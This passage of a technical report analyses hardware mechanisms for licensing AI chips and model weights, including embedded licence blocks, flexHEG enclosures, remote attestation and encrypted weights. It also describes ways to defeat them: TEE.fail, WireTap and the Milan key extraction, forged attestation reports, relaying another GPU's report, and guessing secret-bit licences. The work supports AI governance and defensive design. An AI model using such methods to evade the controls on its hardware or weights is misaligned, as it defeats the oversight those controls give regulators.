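The number of blocks also affects how many nonces the system uses. Petrie's figure of 36 trillion licences over five years contains an error. A thousand blocks on each of a million chips, at two licences per block per day, would use 3.65 trillion. The printed figure fits 10,000 blocks per chip. The conclusion that nonces will not repeat holds with either number of blocks.

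A more serious problem is that the blocks are not fully independent. If they all share one circuit design, a logical flaw in it affects every block. Petrie would therefore put several different designs on each chip. An operator might also rewrite a program to use only parts of the chip that no block controls. To prevent this, auditors would have to check the layout to confirm that several blocks control every path. The blocks would also complicate the chip's physical design, and a fault in them could stop a properly licensed chip.

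### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, puts the check outside the AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues developed the idea in a series of reports for the British research agency ARIA. A separate *guarantee processor*, preferably with an open-source design, sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can inspect and block the data going in and out of the chip. A sealed enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor.

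Because the guarantee processor is programmable, it can enforce more than an on/off licence. It could apply a rule such as "no training run above this size", which the authorised parties could later change. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor should block the chip if the owner misses a regular update, for instance one due every three months.

If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, a circuit wipes the secret keys. It can also permanently ruin the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses on it. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) had the enclosure destroy the chip every time, but the 2025 version makes this optional. The designers keep the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

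Enclosures like this already protect *cryptographic coprocessors*, small devices that store keys and sign messages. As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. No one had publicly broken any of the four, although attackers had broken an older IBM model. An AI chip would be harder to protect because it gives off far more heat, which must escape through the enclosure. False alarms would also cost more, since each one could destroy an expensive chip.

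A battery-free alternative is a *physically unclonable function*, which derives a key from tiny random variations in a physical object. If the object is a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall, drilling through the wall would change the mesh and destroy the key. Petrie and Aarne note that reading the mesh might take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. Losing the key disables the chip only if the chip needs something encrypted with that key, such as its firmware. One employee who leaked an unencrypted copy could unlock every chip.

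A guarantee processor could be deployed without a new generation of AI chips. Petrie and Aarne favour building it into the network interface controller, the component that connects a server's AI chips to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already fits its own controllers to some Nvidia systems, so a company other than the chip maker could supply the replacement. But an attacker may find a retrofitted part easier to separate from the AI chip. An add-on that monitors only network traffic might also miss work that never leaves the server, though it could read the chip's memory directly if the system allowed it.

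### How the designs compare

| | Security module | Embedded blocks | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | The module and its signal to the chip | No single circuit, but identical blocks share design flaws | The guarantee processor, behind the enclosure |
| Added hardware | One small circuit, partly present already | About 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors | A second processor, a sealed enclosure and sensors |
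| Effect on speed | Probably slight, since it checks only occasionally | Probably slight if blocks avoid the chip's busiest paths | Unknown, since all traffic passes through it |
| Readiness | Components on sale, without the licence check or strong physical protection | Published design, needs new chips | Partial prototypes, some versions could fit existing servers |

Ansari considers the guarantee processor's effect on speed an open engineering question, but commercial hardware gives some reason for optimism. The fastest network controllers handle 800 gigabits a second and have built-in encryption circuits. In confidential computing mode, Blackwell also encrypts the traffic between neighbouring AI chips, which Hopper leaves unencrypted. Inspecting the data is harder than encrypting it. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor that could repeat the work of one of the 192 computing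 units on a Blackwell chip, to check that the chip accurately reports what it does. A plain licence check needs far less computing power.

Nobody has published a reliable price for a flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would normally accept a 1 to 2 per cent increase in the cost of a data centre, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with high-level support. The interim report's prototype used off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. Its builders did not intend it to meet the full security requirements.

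The flexHEG designers hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. That now looks out of reach, because in April 2026 Ansari still rated both flexHEGs and embedded off-switches as requiring research and development. CNAS's estimate of up to four years covers only development, and once any new chip was released, older ones would still take time to go out of use.

Ansari recommends adapting existing performance counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements. That makes sense for complicated rules about training. For a licence that only turns a chip on or off, embedded blocks seem better, because they need no enclosure and give an attacker thousands of targets to defeat. A chip could also have both, and Petrie lists secure enclosures among the possible extra protections for the blocks.

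### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware

*Tamper-evident* hardware shows lasting marks when someone interferes with it. The chip may go on working, so the marks matter only if an inspector sees them. *Tamper-proof* hardware should stop the interference from succeeding, usually by disabling itself, as the flexHEG enclosure does. No enclosure can withstand every attack, so engineers often use the more modest term "tamper-responsive".

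The right hardware protection depends on how much the operator minds getting caught. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A minimally adversarial operator might be a cloud company that would use an easy loophole but wouldn't physically tamper with its own servers. Secure Boot and rollback protection may be enough there. A covertly adversarial operator will attack the hardware if it can do so undetected, so tamper evidence combined with inspections can deter it. An openly adversarial operator, such as a state that has withdrawn from a treaty, doesn't care whether tampering is detected, so only a chip that stops working when tampered with will constrain it.

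*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* bases its argument for deterrence on a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. An operator who wants to stay hidden won't cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. Inspectors can make detection likely without opening every chip. Suppose an operator has tampered with 1,000 of its 10,000 chips. Inspectors who examine 50 at random, and recognise tampering when they see it, will find at least one altered chip 99.5 per cent of the time. If the operator has altered only 100, the chance falls to about 40 per cent. Inspections are therefore good at catching large-scale cheating but fairly poor at catching a small secret project.

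Ansari bases the case for tamper evidence on what attackers can afford. Companies trying to avoid licensing costs would mostly look for weak firmware or faulty licence checks, which existing protections can in principle stop. Well-funded groups outside government could use commercial equipment to glitch a chip or measure its power use, but only on selected chips. Governments have laboratories that can open and rewire a chip, but even they could not do this economically to thousands of chips. Ansari therefore argues that imperfect hardware is enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups, and leaves traces that inspectors can find when the attacker is a state. Ansari compares this approach to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for evidence that a country has diverted nuclear material.

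This argument is persuasive for a treaty whose members want to remain in it and allow inspections, which Ansari rates as feasible with today's methods. But tamper evidence adds almost nothing for smuggled chips, which were the original reason for licensing, because an inspector can't examine a chip whose location is unknown and the smuggler has already accepted the risk of punishment.

Even at known sites, inspection takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous, and Petrie and Aarne mention that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. They suggest combining several kinds of seal with round-the-clock cameras, which data centres usually already have. With governments, Ansari worries more about a weakness inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run and leave no broken seal to find.

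### Keys that nobody can replace

Petrie's blocks have the authority's public key wired into the circuit. No one can change the key after manufacture, so an operator can't substitute another. For the same reason, the authority can't replace it if the signature scheme becomes insecure. Someone who learned to forge signatures could then license every affected chip indefinitely, and refusing to renew a licence would no longer have an effect. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that when a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the only remedy is to replace the hardware.

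Updatable firmware reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A flexHEG could receive a new licence scheme in an update, but it would have to verify that update with the old scheme. An authority could make the change safely if it acted before anyone could forge updates under the old scheme. After that, forgers could send their own updates. Nvidia's security processor has a similar limit at its lowest layer, because no update can change the code in its read-only memory.

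Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, and Nvidia's security processor checks signatures made with the older RSA. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both, and advances in mathematics might weaken a scheme sooner. Petrie also warns that governments may secretly know of weaknesses in RSA or other algorithms. The hardware may run for five years or more, and its designer can't rule out such weaknesses, so relying on a single hardwired scheme is risky.

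Petrie proposes mixing several cryptographic schemes on each chip. Some blocks would use ECDSA, some would use other public-key schemes, including several that should resist quantum computers, and some would share a secret key with the authority. An attacker who could forge one kind of signature would unlock only the blocks that use it, and the chip needs all its blocks to work properly. The authority could keep signing with the broken scheme alongside the sound ones, so honest operators would notice no change.

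Petrie describes a block with no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and the authority has a copy. Each nonce picks out 50 of them, and a valid licence has to contain those 50 bits. After about a hundred monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half the secret, which leaves about 25 unknown bits in a typical request. Trying all 2^25 possible answers at one guess per second would take about a year.

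This estimate looks too optimistic. Some nonces will by chance select mostly bits that the attacker already knows. About one in 6,500 would leave 12 or fewer bits unknown, which would take at most 4,096 guesses. An attacker who could request a new nonce every second, and keep guessing once a favourable one appeared, might finish in about three hours. The attacker would have to repeat this for every such block. Designers could make the attack much harder by requiring more bits per licence or limiting the number of requests.

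When schemes are mixed, the blocks that share secrets with the authority lack the main advantage of Petrie's ECDSA blocks, which is that the chip contains nothing worth stealing. The authority must also keep a database of the secrets in every chip, and a thief who copied the database could license all of those blocks.

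## Remote attestation: proving what is running

A valid licence shows a chip that the authority has approved it. The authority also needs evidence about the chip, and *remote attestation* provides better evidence than the operator's own statements. The hardware sends a remote party a signed report of which device it is and what software it has loaded. A regulator could turn chips on and off without attestation, but would need it to permit an approved model while refusing a copy with its safeguards removed.

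The usual vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9334. People often call it a standard, but its formal status is "informational". It defines roles and messages and leaves the exact protocol to others. The main roles are:

- The *attester* is the device that produces evidence about itself. In a licensing scheme this is the operator's server.
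- The *verifier* checks the evidence and produces a result.
- The *relying party* uses that result to make a decision, such as whether to issue a licence.

A regulator could be both verifier and relying party. It could instead accept results from a service that the chip manufacturer runs, which would save work but make the regulator depend on the manufacturer's honesty.

Birkholz and colleagues list one use of attestation that is close to a licence. A protected timer inside a device forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. This is meant to free machines from malicious software that blocks updates. A licensed chip would work the same way, except that it would stop computing instead of restarting.

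### From start-up to licence

Suppose a company wants another week's licence for its server, and the regulator will grant one only if the server is running a particular approved model.

The server starts collecting evidence when it powers on. As with Secure Boot, each program hashes the next one before starting it. A measured start-up stores each hash, or *measurement*, where the measured program can't alter it, and runs the program even if it is unapproved, whereas Secure Boot would refuse to start it. Nothing measures the first program, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's claims about it.

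This chain doesn't automatically include the AI model, because the server loads the weights later, from disk. The software that loads them must also hash them and add the hash to the record. A model with 229 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 115 gigabytes, which a server could hash in about a minute at 2 gigabytes a second. A company that fine-tuned its model every week would need a new approval every week, because fine-tuning changes the hash.

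The regulator now sends the server a nonce. The protected part of the server combines the nonce with the measurements and signs them with its *attestation key*, a private key that should never leave the hardware. The nonce shows that the server signed the report after the regulator asked for it, so the company can't reuse last month's report. The report could also contain the nonce that the chip issues in Petrie's licence design, so the regulator would know which chip had asked for the licence.

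Next, the regulator checks that the signature came from real hardware. The report comes with the manufacturer's certificate for the device's key, and perhaps further certificates linking it to a root key the regulator already trusts. A valid chain of certificates proves only that the device is genuine. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an employer that admits its own laptops to its network but not every healthy laptop of the same make. A licensing authority would likewise need a register of the devices it was willing to license.

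The regulator then compares the measurements with *reference values*, the hashes of software it accepts. The chip manufacturer would supply the values for firmware. For the model, the regulator could hash the copy it evaluated.

If everything matches, the regulator signs a licence containing the device ID, the chip's nonce, the allowance and the approved measurement. Petrie's 2024 licence has no field for the measurement, but a licence for a particular model would need one. Without it, the company could attest with the approved model, collect the licence, and restart the server with a different model. With it, the chip can compare the measurement with the loaded software at every start.

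A nonce can't prevent the server from changing after it signs the report. The measurements may also be much older than the signature. A server that started on 1 March and attests on 29 March sends a new signature on four-week-old hashes. Those hashes are still accurate if nobody could have altered the software since startup, so the hardware has to protect the software while it runs.

### Attesting a processor and a GPU together

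A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator can't read or alter what is running there. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolate single programs. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), which is then called a *confidential virtual machine*.

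Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own firmware, so the verifier needs evidence about both the main processor and the GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing mode work together. The hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory, the link from the processor to each GPU, and the links between GPUs. The processor signs a report about the virtual machine's software, and each GPU signs one about itself. A GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the chain of evidence passes the checks.

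Intel documents an arrangement with two independent verifiers, in which its own service checks the processor and NVIDIA's compares the GPU's evidence with stored "golden measurements". According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the GPU result shows whether the nonce matches, whether the measurements match the reference values, and which driver and firmware versions the GPU is using. NVIDIA also runs a service that lets verifiers check whether a certificate is still valid.

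These entries identify the GPU's software but not the AI model, because the GPU treats weights as ordinary data. Software in the virtual machine has to supply the hash of the weights. A regulator would therefore have to trust Intel to vouch for the processor, the processor to measure that software correctly, and the software to report the correct hash.

Outsiders can check only some of Nvidia's part of this chain. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) modifies and tests the GPU's kernel module, the only open-source component, but has to rely on educated guesses about some of the others.

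### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid measured how much these protections slow down AI work. They used one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight Blackwell-generation Nvidia B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with and without the protections, using the same disks and GPUs.

| Workload | Loss of throughput with protections on |
|---|---|
| Generating text on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
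| Generating text on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Generating text on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |
| Generating text on one GPU, untuned software | 35 to 39% |

The four- and eight-GPU text tests used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters. Training has more overhead because the GPUs exchange more data over their encrypted links.

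The large slowdown in untuned software comes mainly from the encrypted channel that carries instructions from the processor to the GPU. Starting one piece of work on the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with the protections on and 3.45 with them off. Asad and Grunseid built a test that imitates one step of text generation, with about 181 of these instructions, and the protections lengthened it from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. Recording the whole step in advance and submitting it as a single unit reduced the slowdown to 4 per cent. The extra time per instruction accounts for only about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds that the protections added, so something else, perhaps encrypted copying, must account for the rest.

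Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but their paired comparisons isolate the performance loss well. An earlier study, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), also found a fairly small loss of 4 to 8 per cent on the older H100. The loss shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once and longer inputs. In the same study, Llama 2 models running on Intel processors without a GPU lost less than 10 per cent of throughput in most set-ups, though the loss with TDX was 12 to 24 per cent when the work ran across two processors.

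All these figures measure the performance overhead of isolation and encryption. Asad and Grunseid didn't time attestation or test whether the protections were secure. Attestation time hardly matters for a weekly licence, because even five minutes is only 0.05 per cent of a week. Speed therefore seems a weak objection to attesting deployed models, as long as operators tune their software.

### What a genuine report leaves open

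A genuine report can show that a particular device loaded particular firmware, software and weights, but not that the model is safe. A matching hash means the server has the same file the regulator evaluated, but the evaluation may have missed something. If someone discovers a dangerous ability six months later, the hash will still match. The regulator would then have to remove that hash from its approved list and stop renewing licences for it.

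The software around the model raises the same problem. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives an example from Google's cloud. Google signs the measurements of the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, so a customer can confirm that the firmware is the version Google intended. But Google hasn't published the source code, so the customer would have to reverse-engineer the firmware to find out what it does.

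Some things that affect a virtual machine may not appear in the measurements. When the virtual machine starts, the host computer gives it configuration tables that can contain small programs. The post cites research in which a malicious host used these tables to tamper with a confidential virtual machine. TDX can measure the tables, but according to the post, Google publishes no signed reference values to compare the measurements with.

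An AI model also receives instructions, documents and tools after it has loaded. With the same weights, and therefore the same hash, it could translate a contract for one customer and write fraudulent emails for another. The attestation report identifies the chip but not the person who benefits from its work, who might be renting the server through a front company. It also can't show whether the operator publishes the output, sells it or trains another model on it. To establish any of this, an authority would need evidence from outside the machine, such as customer records.

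An attestation report doesn't necessarily show where the machine is or who can open it. The post's author says that Google's published firmware would also run on a computer in a basement, and the report would look exactly like one from a Google data centre. This matters a great deal if someone with physical access can steal the attestation key.

### Forged reports

In September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted an SGX attestation key using WireTap, an attack that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. With the key, an attacker can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code with no protection, according to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack needs physical access and less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics.

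A month later, an overlapping team (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*) extended the attack to servers with newer DDR5 memory. Their equipment again cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted keys from Intel machines with Intel's highest trust rating and used them to sign false SGX and TDX reports. On AMD's Zen 5 servers, they extracted a signing key from software inside a confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key.

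Chuang and colleagues defeated the joint attestation without stealing a key from an Nvidia chip. They forged the processor's report and presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They could then pass the checks while running GPU work outside any TEE. As SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains, Nvidia's system relies on the confidential virtual machine as its anchor, so breaking the virtual machine's attestation also breaks the GPU's.

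A company could use this trick to keep one compliant GPU for attestation and run something else on the others. Device IDs would limit the damage, because a licence issued to the compliant GPU would not start a different one. But if software in the virtual machine enforced the licence, the company could replace that software as well.

The third attack needs no physical access. It affects the first AMD processors with SEV-SNP, the EPYC 7003 series known as Milan. AMD had designed their attestation keys to prevent old firmware from being passed off as new. Each processor has a permanent root secret, which the start-up code hashes repeatedly before giving the result to the firmware, using fewer hashes for newer firmware. In a simplified example where the highest version number is 255, version 12 gets the secret after 243 hashes and version 13 gets it after 242. Version 13 can calculate version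 12's value by hashing once more, but version 12 can't reverse a hash to find version 13's. A flaw in old firmware should therefore not expose the keys of newer firmware.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root secret, with which they could forge a valid report for any firmware version. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which the operator of a licensed server would normally have.

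AMD and the researchers disagree about how serious this is. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first stage as an old attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that doesn't work on modern firmware. Shen and Qin reproduce AMD's reply about the second stage, extracting the secret, which was that no action was necessary because the attack depends on the first stage. But an operator who wants to cheat can put the old firmware back, extract the secret, and then claim to be running the latest version. AMD's fix doesn't protect against that operator, so Shen and Qin seem to have the better argument for licensing purposes. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so it remains unclear whether later generations have the same weakness.

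| Attack | Affected products | Access needed | What the attackers extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory | Physical | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Physical | Intel attestation keys, and on AMD a key belonging to a program |
| Milan attack | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC 7003 | Control of the host's software and firmware | Root secret behind the attestation keys |

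The manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks like the first two. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and states that AMD plans no mitigations. AMD has sometimes issued fixes anyway. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware fixes from December 2025 for a different physical attack that the company also considered outside its threat model.

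This policy is reasonable for the customers that Intel and AMD had in mind. A hospital that rents a cloud server worries about hackers and curious administrators, and can rely on the cloud company's guards to keep strangers away from the hardware. A licensing scheme can't rely on those guards, because the company that employs them may be the one violating its licence.

### Stealing the chip's key

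A chip needs only the authority's public key to check a licence, but it needs a secret key to attest, because it must prove that a report came from that chip and no other. Birkholz and colleagues call the confidentiality of this secret key "vital" and add that in many cases even the device's owner must be unable to extract it.

Suppose a company extracts the attestation key from one of its own chips. It still can't forge a licence, but it can sign a false report that the chip is running the approved model. Because the signature is valid, the regulator believes the report and issues a genuine licence.

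How much the company gains from a stolen attestation key depends on what the chip checks for itself. If the licence only turns the chip on, the company can run any model until the licence expires. If the licence also contains the approved measurement and the chip compares it with the loaded software, the company has to defeat that check too. In both cases the regulator can still refuse the next licence, so the theft weakens its knowledge of what the chip is running more than its power to stop the chip. If attestation reports became worthless, the regulator could still license whole chips, but it could no longer rely on attestation to tell an approved model from a dangerous one.

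The licence check contains no secret, but an attacker can still try to alter its result. Battering RAM, published by other researchers at about the same time as WireTap, mainly attacks the *integrity* of protected memory (its protection against unauthorised changes). This is the more worrying kind of attack for a licence check that runs in an ordinary server's memory, though a check inside a secure element would be less exposed.

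A forger with one stolen key could also sign reports for any number of servers that don't exist. A regulator that allowed only one current licence per registered device would notice the duplicates, but not if the reports used anonymous attestation, which hides which device signed them.

Forged reports could also come from the manufacturer. The Ritual employee suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of every processor they ship, and that a government could compel them to hand over those keys. The employee acknowledges that this is speculation. But if the manufacturer is based in a rival country, a state would have to consider the possibility before relying on the reports in a treaty.

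### Knowing where the machine is

The quickest response to these attacks is to accept reports only from known machines in known places. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this by letting a verifier trust the keys of individual devices instead of every device from one manufacturer. One reason they give is that physical possession of a device makes several kinds of attack possible.

Many blockchain networks had relied on attestation so that strangers could join with their own servers. According to the Ritual employee's post, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had controls on who could join beyond a valid attestation report or added them afterwards. Some of these networks had a lot of money at stake, so this is fairly strong evidence that attestation isn't enough when the operator has a reason to cheat.

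A known location helps only if somebody trustworthy controls access to it. Intel has published a method called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data-centre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. If somebody may have stolen the processor's keys, a factory reset gives it a new identity and the old endorsement no longer applies. When Intel published the method, the tools for it had not shipped, and AMD had announced no equivalent. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm which provider holds a machine, but they have to check each processor.

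Google could use an endorsement to assure a regulator that its customers can't open the company's servers, but the same endorsement would do little to reassure a regulator that suspected Google itself. A licensing scheme would need someone independent of the operator to vouch for the machine, such as an inspector or the owner of a building where the operator rents space.

Inspectors would also have to watch the hardware fairly closely. TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, according to the post, so monthly visits would leave the operator plenty of opportunities to carry it out. Tamper-evident seals and cameras could help against physical attacks, but the Milan attack wouldn't break a seal.

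Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried to check a GPU's identity and location without relying on the manufacturer's keys. Their program measures how long each part of the GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory. The resulting pattern hardly changed during six hours at full load, and it reliably distinguished the two GPUs they compared. But these were different products, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can tell apart two GPUs of the same model. They cite earlier work by others for that.

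Alpay and Alpay found the GPU's location by timing signals between the server and computers in known places. A signal in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so if the shortest round trip takes 0.79 milliseconds, the server can be at most 79 kilometres away. By combining measurements from 168 computers, they placed a B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. An operator can delay signals to make a server look farther away, but can't speed them up to make it look closer.

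An operator could still cheat the timing test by placing an ordinary computer at the approved site to relay answers for a GPU elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay rely on the memory pattern to expose the substitute, but the operator could presumably record the real GPU's pattern and have the relay send the recording, since no hardware key signs the pattern. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their method is weaker than hardware attestation and isn't tamper-proof. It could help a regulator check the location of a cooperative operator's chips, but it doesn't replace physical custody, and 44 kilometres is too coarse to identify a building.

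Newer hardware could remove the weakness behind WireTap and TEE.fail. The affected processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same value, so an observer can recognise repetitions. Earlier SGX processors for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel changed the method to protect up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues describe combining that capacity with the older protection as an open research problem. They also report that, according to Intel, no update can fix the encryption circuits in existing processors.

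A regulator could refuse attestation reports from the affected generations, but when TEE.fail came out, that would have excluded nearly every TEE-equipped server on sale.

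## Licensing model copies and running instances

A chip licence works partly because chips are hard to copy. An attacker who defeats the check on one chip can use only that chip and has to repeat the work on the next. A model, however, is a file, and even one with 229 billion parameters can fit on a 128-gigabyte memory card. Anyone who obtains one unprotected copy of the weights can duplicate them in minutes and run the duplicates on any suitable hardware, and no authority can make those copies expire.

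An operator could ignore a signed permission stored next to the weights, so the permission has to control something the model needs to work properly. The developer can encrypt the weights and use the decryption key as the permission, or alter the model so that it gives useful answers only with a valid permission. Companies already sell products that use encrypted weights, but a model that enforces its own licence even when the operator can read and edit the weights is still mostly theoretical.

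Both methods constrain the people who receive a model, but not the developer, who normally keeps an unencrypted copy. To license the developer too, an authority would have to license the developer's chips or take control of the key before training finished.

### The AIGovTool prototype

The demonstration that Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute published in November 2023 is called AIGovTool. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a *custodian*, who owns a valuable model, and a *borrower*, who wants to run it on a server of its own but whom the custodian doesn't trust with the weights. The custodian acts as the authority and the borrower is the operator. It works like this:

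1. The custodian ships the borrower a server with an Intel SGX enclave. The enclave's code contains the limits on use, but the model isn't there yet.
2. The custodian starts a server of its own and sets a budget, the number of queries that an end user may make.
3. The enclave starts up and sends the custodian an attestation report. The custodian checks that the enclave is genuine and has loaded the expected code.
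4. The enclave and the custodian agree on a secret encryption key, and the custodian sends the model over the encrypted connection.
5. An end user sends a query. If the budget allows it, the enclave runs the model and returns the answer.
6. When the budget runs out, the enclave asks the custodian for more, and the custodian approves or refuses.
7. The custodian can shut down its own server at any time, after which every query fails.

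Mithril Security gives two accounts of the budget check, which differ in how fast the off-switch works. In its description of the demonstration, the enclave checks with the custodian before every query, so the model stops at the first query after the custodian's server goes down. In its list of steps, the enclave checks the budget itself and contacts the custodian only to get more. A borrower with 10,000 unused queries could then presumably go on using them after the server goes down, much like an operator with a stock of chip licences. Mithril Security's claim that all further queries fail fits only the first account.

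The borrower can't evade the budget by restarting the enclave, as long as the custodian keeps a record. The enclave always starts without a model, so it has to attest again, and the custodian can refuse to send the weights.

The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a small neural network that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest images, on a third-generation Intel Xeon processor. The enclave refused requests from a user who had reached the quota, and from everyone once the custodian's server was off, which showed that the parts worked together. It didn't show that the scheme works for a large model, on GPUs, or against a borrower who attacks the hardware. The code builds on BlindAI, an earlier Mithril Security project that the security firm Quarkslab had audited, but a software audit doesn't cover attacks on the processor. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for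 safe AI deployment* (2023) says that the prototype was "not necessarily deployable as is", because of the performance of Intel processors and because some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures.

WireTap later justified that caution by extracting attestation keys from SGX on third-generation Xeon servers. A borrower with such a key could pose as an enclave in step 3, without running one, and receive the model in step 4. This is much worse than a forged report in a chip licensing scheme, which gets the operator a licence that expires in a week. The borrower gets the weights, and refusing renewals afterwards has no effect. A single successful attack anywhere could permanently end control of that model.

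The institute suggested that a country like the United States could build on this work to lease advanced models to its allies. An allied government seems a plausible customer, since it would have a lot to lose if it were caught stealing the weights. But as of April 2025, Mithril Security had not changed the prototype's code since the day the institute announced the project, and it no longer maintains BlindAI.

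### Encrypted weights on GPUs

Enclaves can now hold much larger models, usually with little loss of speed. Chrapek and colleagues consider trusted execution environments currently the only practical way to protect a language model while it runs on someone else's machine.

The nearest current equivalent of AIGovTool for large models is a reference architecture from Nvidia, a blueprint other companies can follow to run a proprietary model on a customer's own servers. The developer delivers the weights encrypted and keeps control of the keys throughout. The customer's server starts a confidential virtual machine, and attestation covers the hardware, the software, the policy for running it and the state of the GPUs. According to Nvidia, the software can read the weights inside its protected memory only after a key-release service checks this evidence.

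Storing encrypted weights on the server and sending only the key after each attestation is more practical than sending the whole model each time. A 115-gigabyte model takes about 15 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit a second, while a typical key is 32 bytes long. The same encrypted file could be stored on a thousand servers, and only those that had received a key could use it.

Releasing a key lets a model start but doesn't limit how long it runs. For key release to work as a periodic licence, the software in the enclave would also have to erase the key and the decrypted weights after a fixed time or number of queries, unless the developer or a regulator approved an extension. Attestation could confirm that the software contains this rule, because the rule would be part of the measured code. A time limit would need a clock that the operator can't set back. A query limit wouldn't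 need a clock, but the enclave would have to keep its count through a restart or get it from the key-release service.

AIGovTool lets the custodian track how much the model is used, whereas in the virtual-machine version of Nvidia's blueprint, the customer decides what operational data anyone may log or keep. To enforce a query budget under the blueprint, a regulator would need the customer to give up some of that control, or would have to trust the enclave to count queries without reporting them.

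Several companies already protect commercial models in this way. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI, which use this protection on Blackwell GPUs, and the speech company Deepgram, which works with the security firm Fortanix. Google offers its Gemini models on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud, which supported confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

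Gemini has since moved further from Google's control. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a Dell machine with eight Nvidia GPUs that the cloud company Cirrascale began offering in April 2026. Cirrascale or its customer owns the machine, which can run without a connection to Google. According to Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, the weights exist only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone violates the confidential computing protections, the machine shuts down and records the violation, and the customer has to send it back. Customers get new versions of Gemini by connecting the machine to Google over a private link or by having Cirrascale swap it for another server.

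If the seller's details are accurate, Google already trusts such hardware to protect one of its most valuable assets, which is better evidence of commercial confidence than any prototype. It isn't evidence of a licence, though, because the machine Driggers describes stops when it loses power or detects tampering, and he mentions no expiry date. A customer who left it running undisturbed could presumably keep using an old version after Google wanted to withdraw it, because Google has no connection through which to stop it. An expiring permission would close this gap. Customers already have to contact Google or Cirrascale again for each new version, so requiring renewal every few months might add little burden.

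Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted once they are loaded into GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing model theft, describes that memory as access-controlled but unencrypted. It argues convincingly that decrypting the weights would slow the GPU down too much, because the GPU reads them every time it produces a piece of text. If this is right, the weights depend on the GPU to block unauthorised reads. Reading them directly from the memory would take more than the cheap equipment used in WireTap, because the memory is sealed in the same package as the processor. But the stolen weights of a leading model might be worth far more than the laboratory equipment needed to extract them.

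### A permission built into the model

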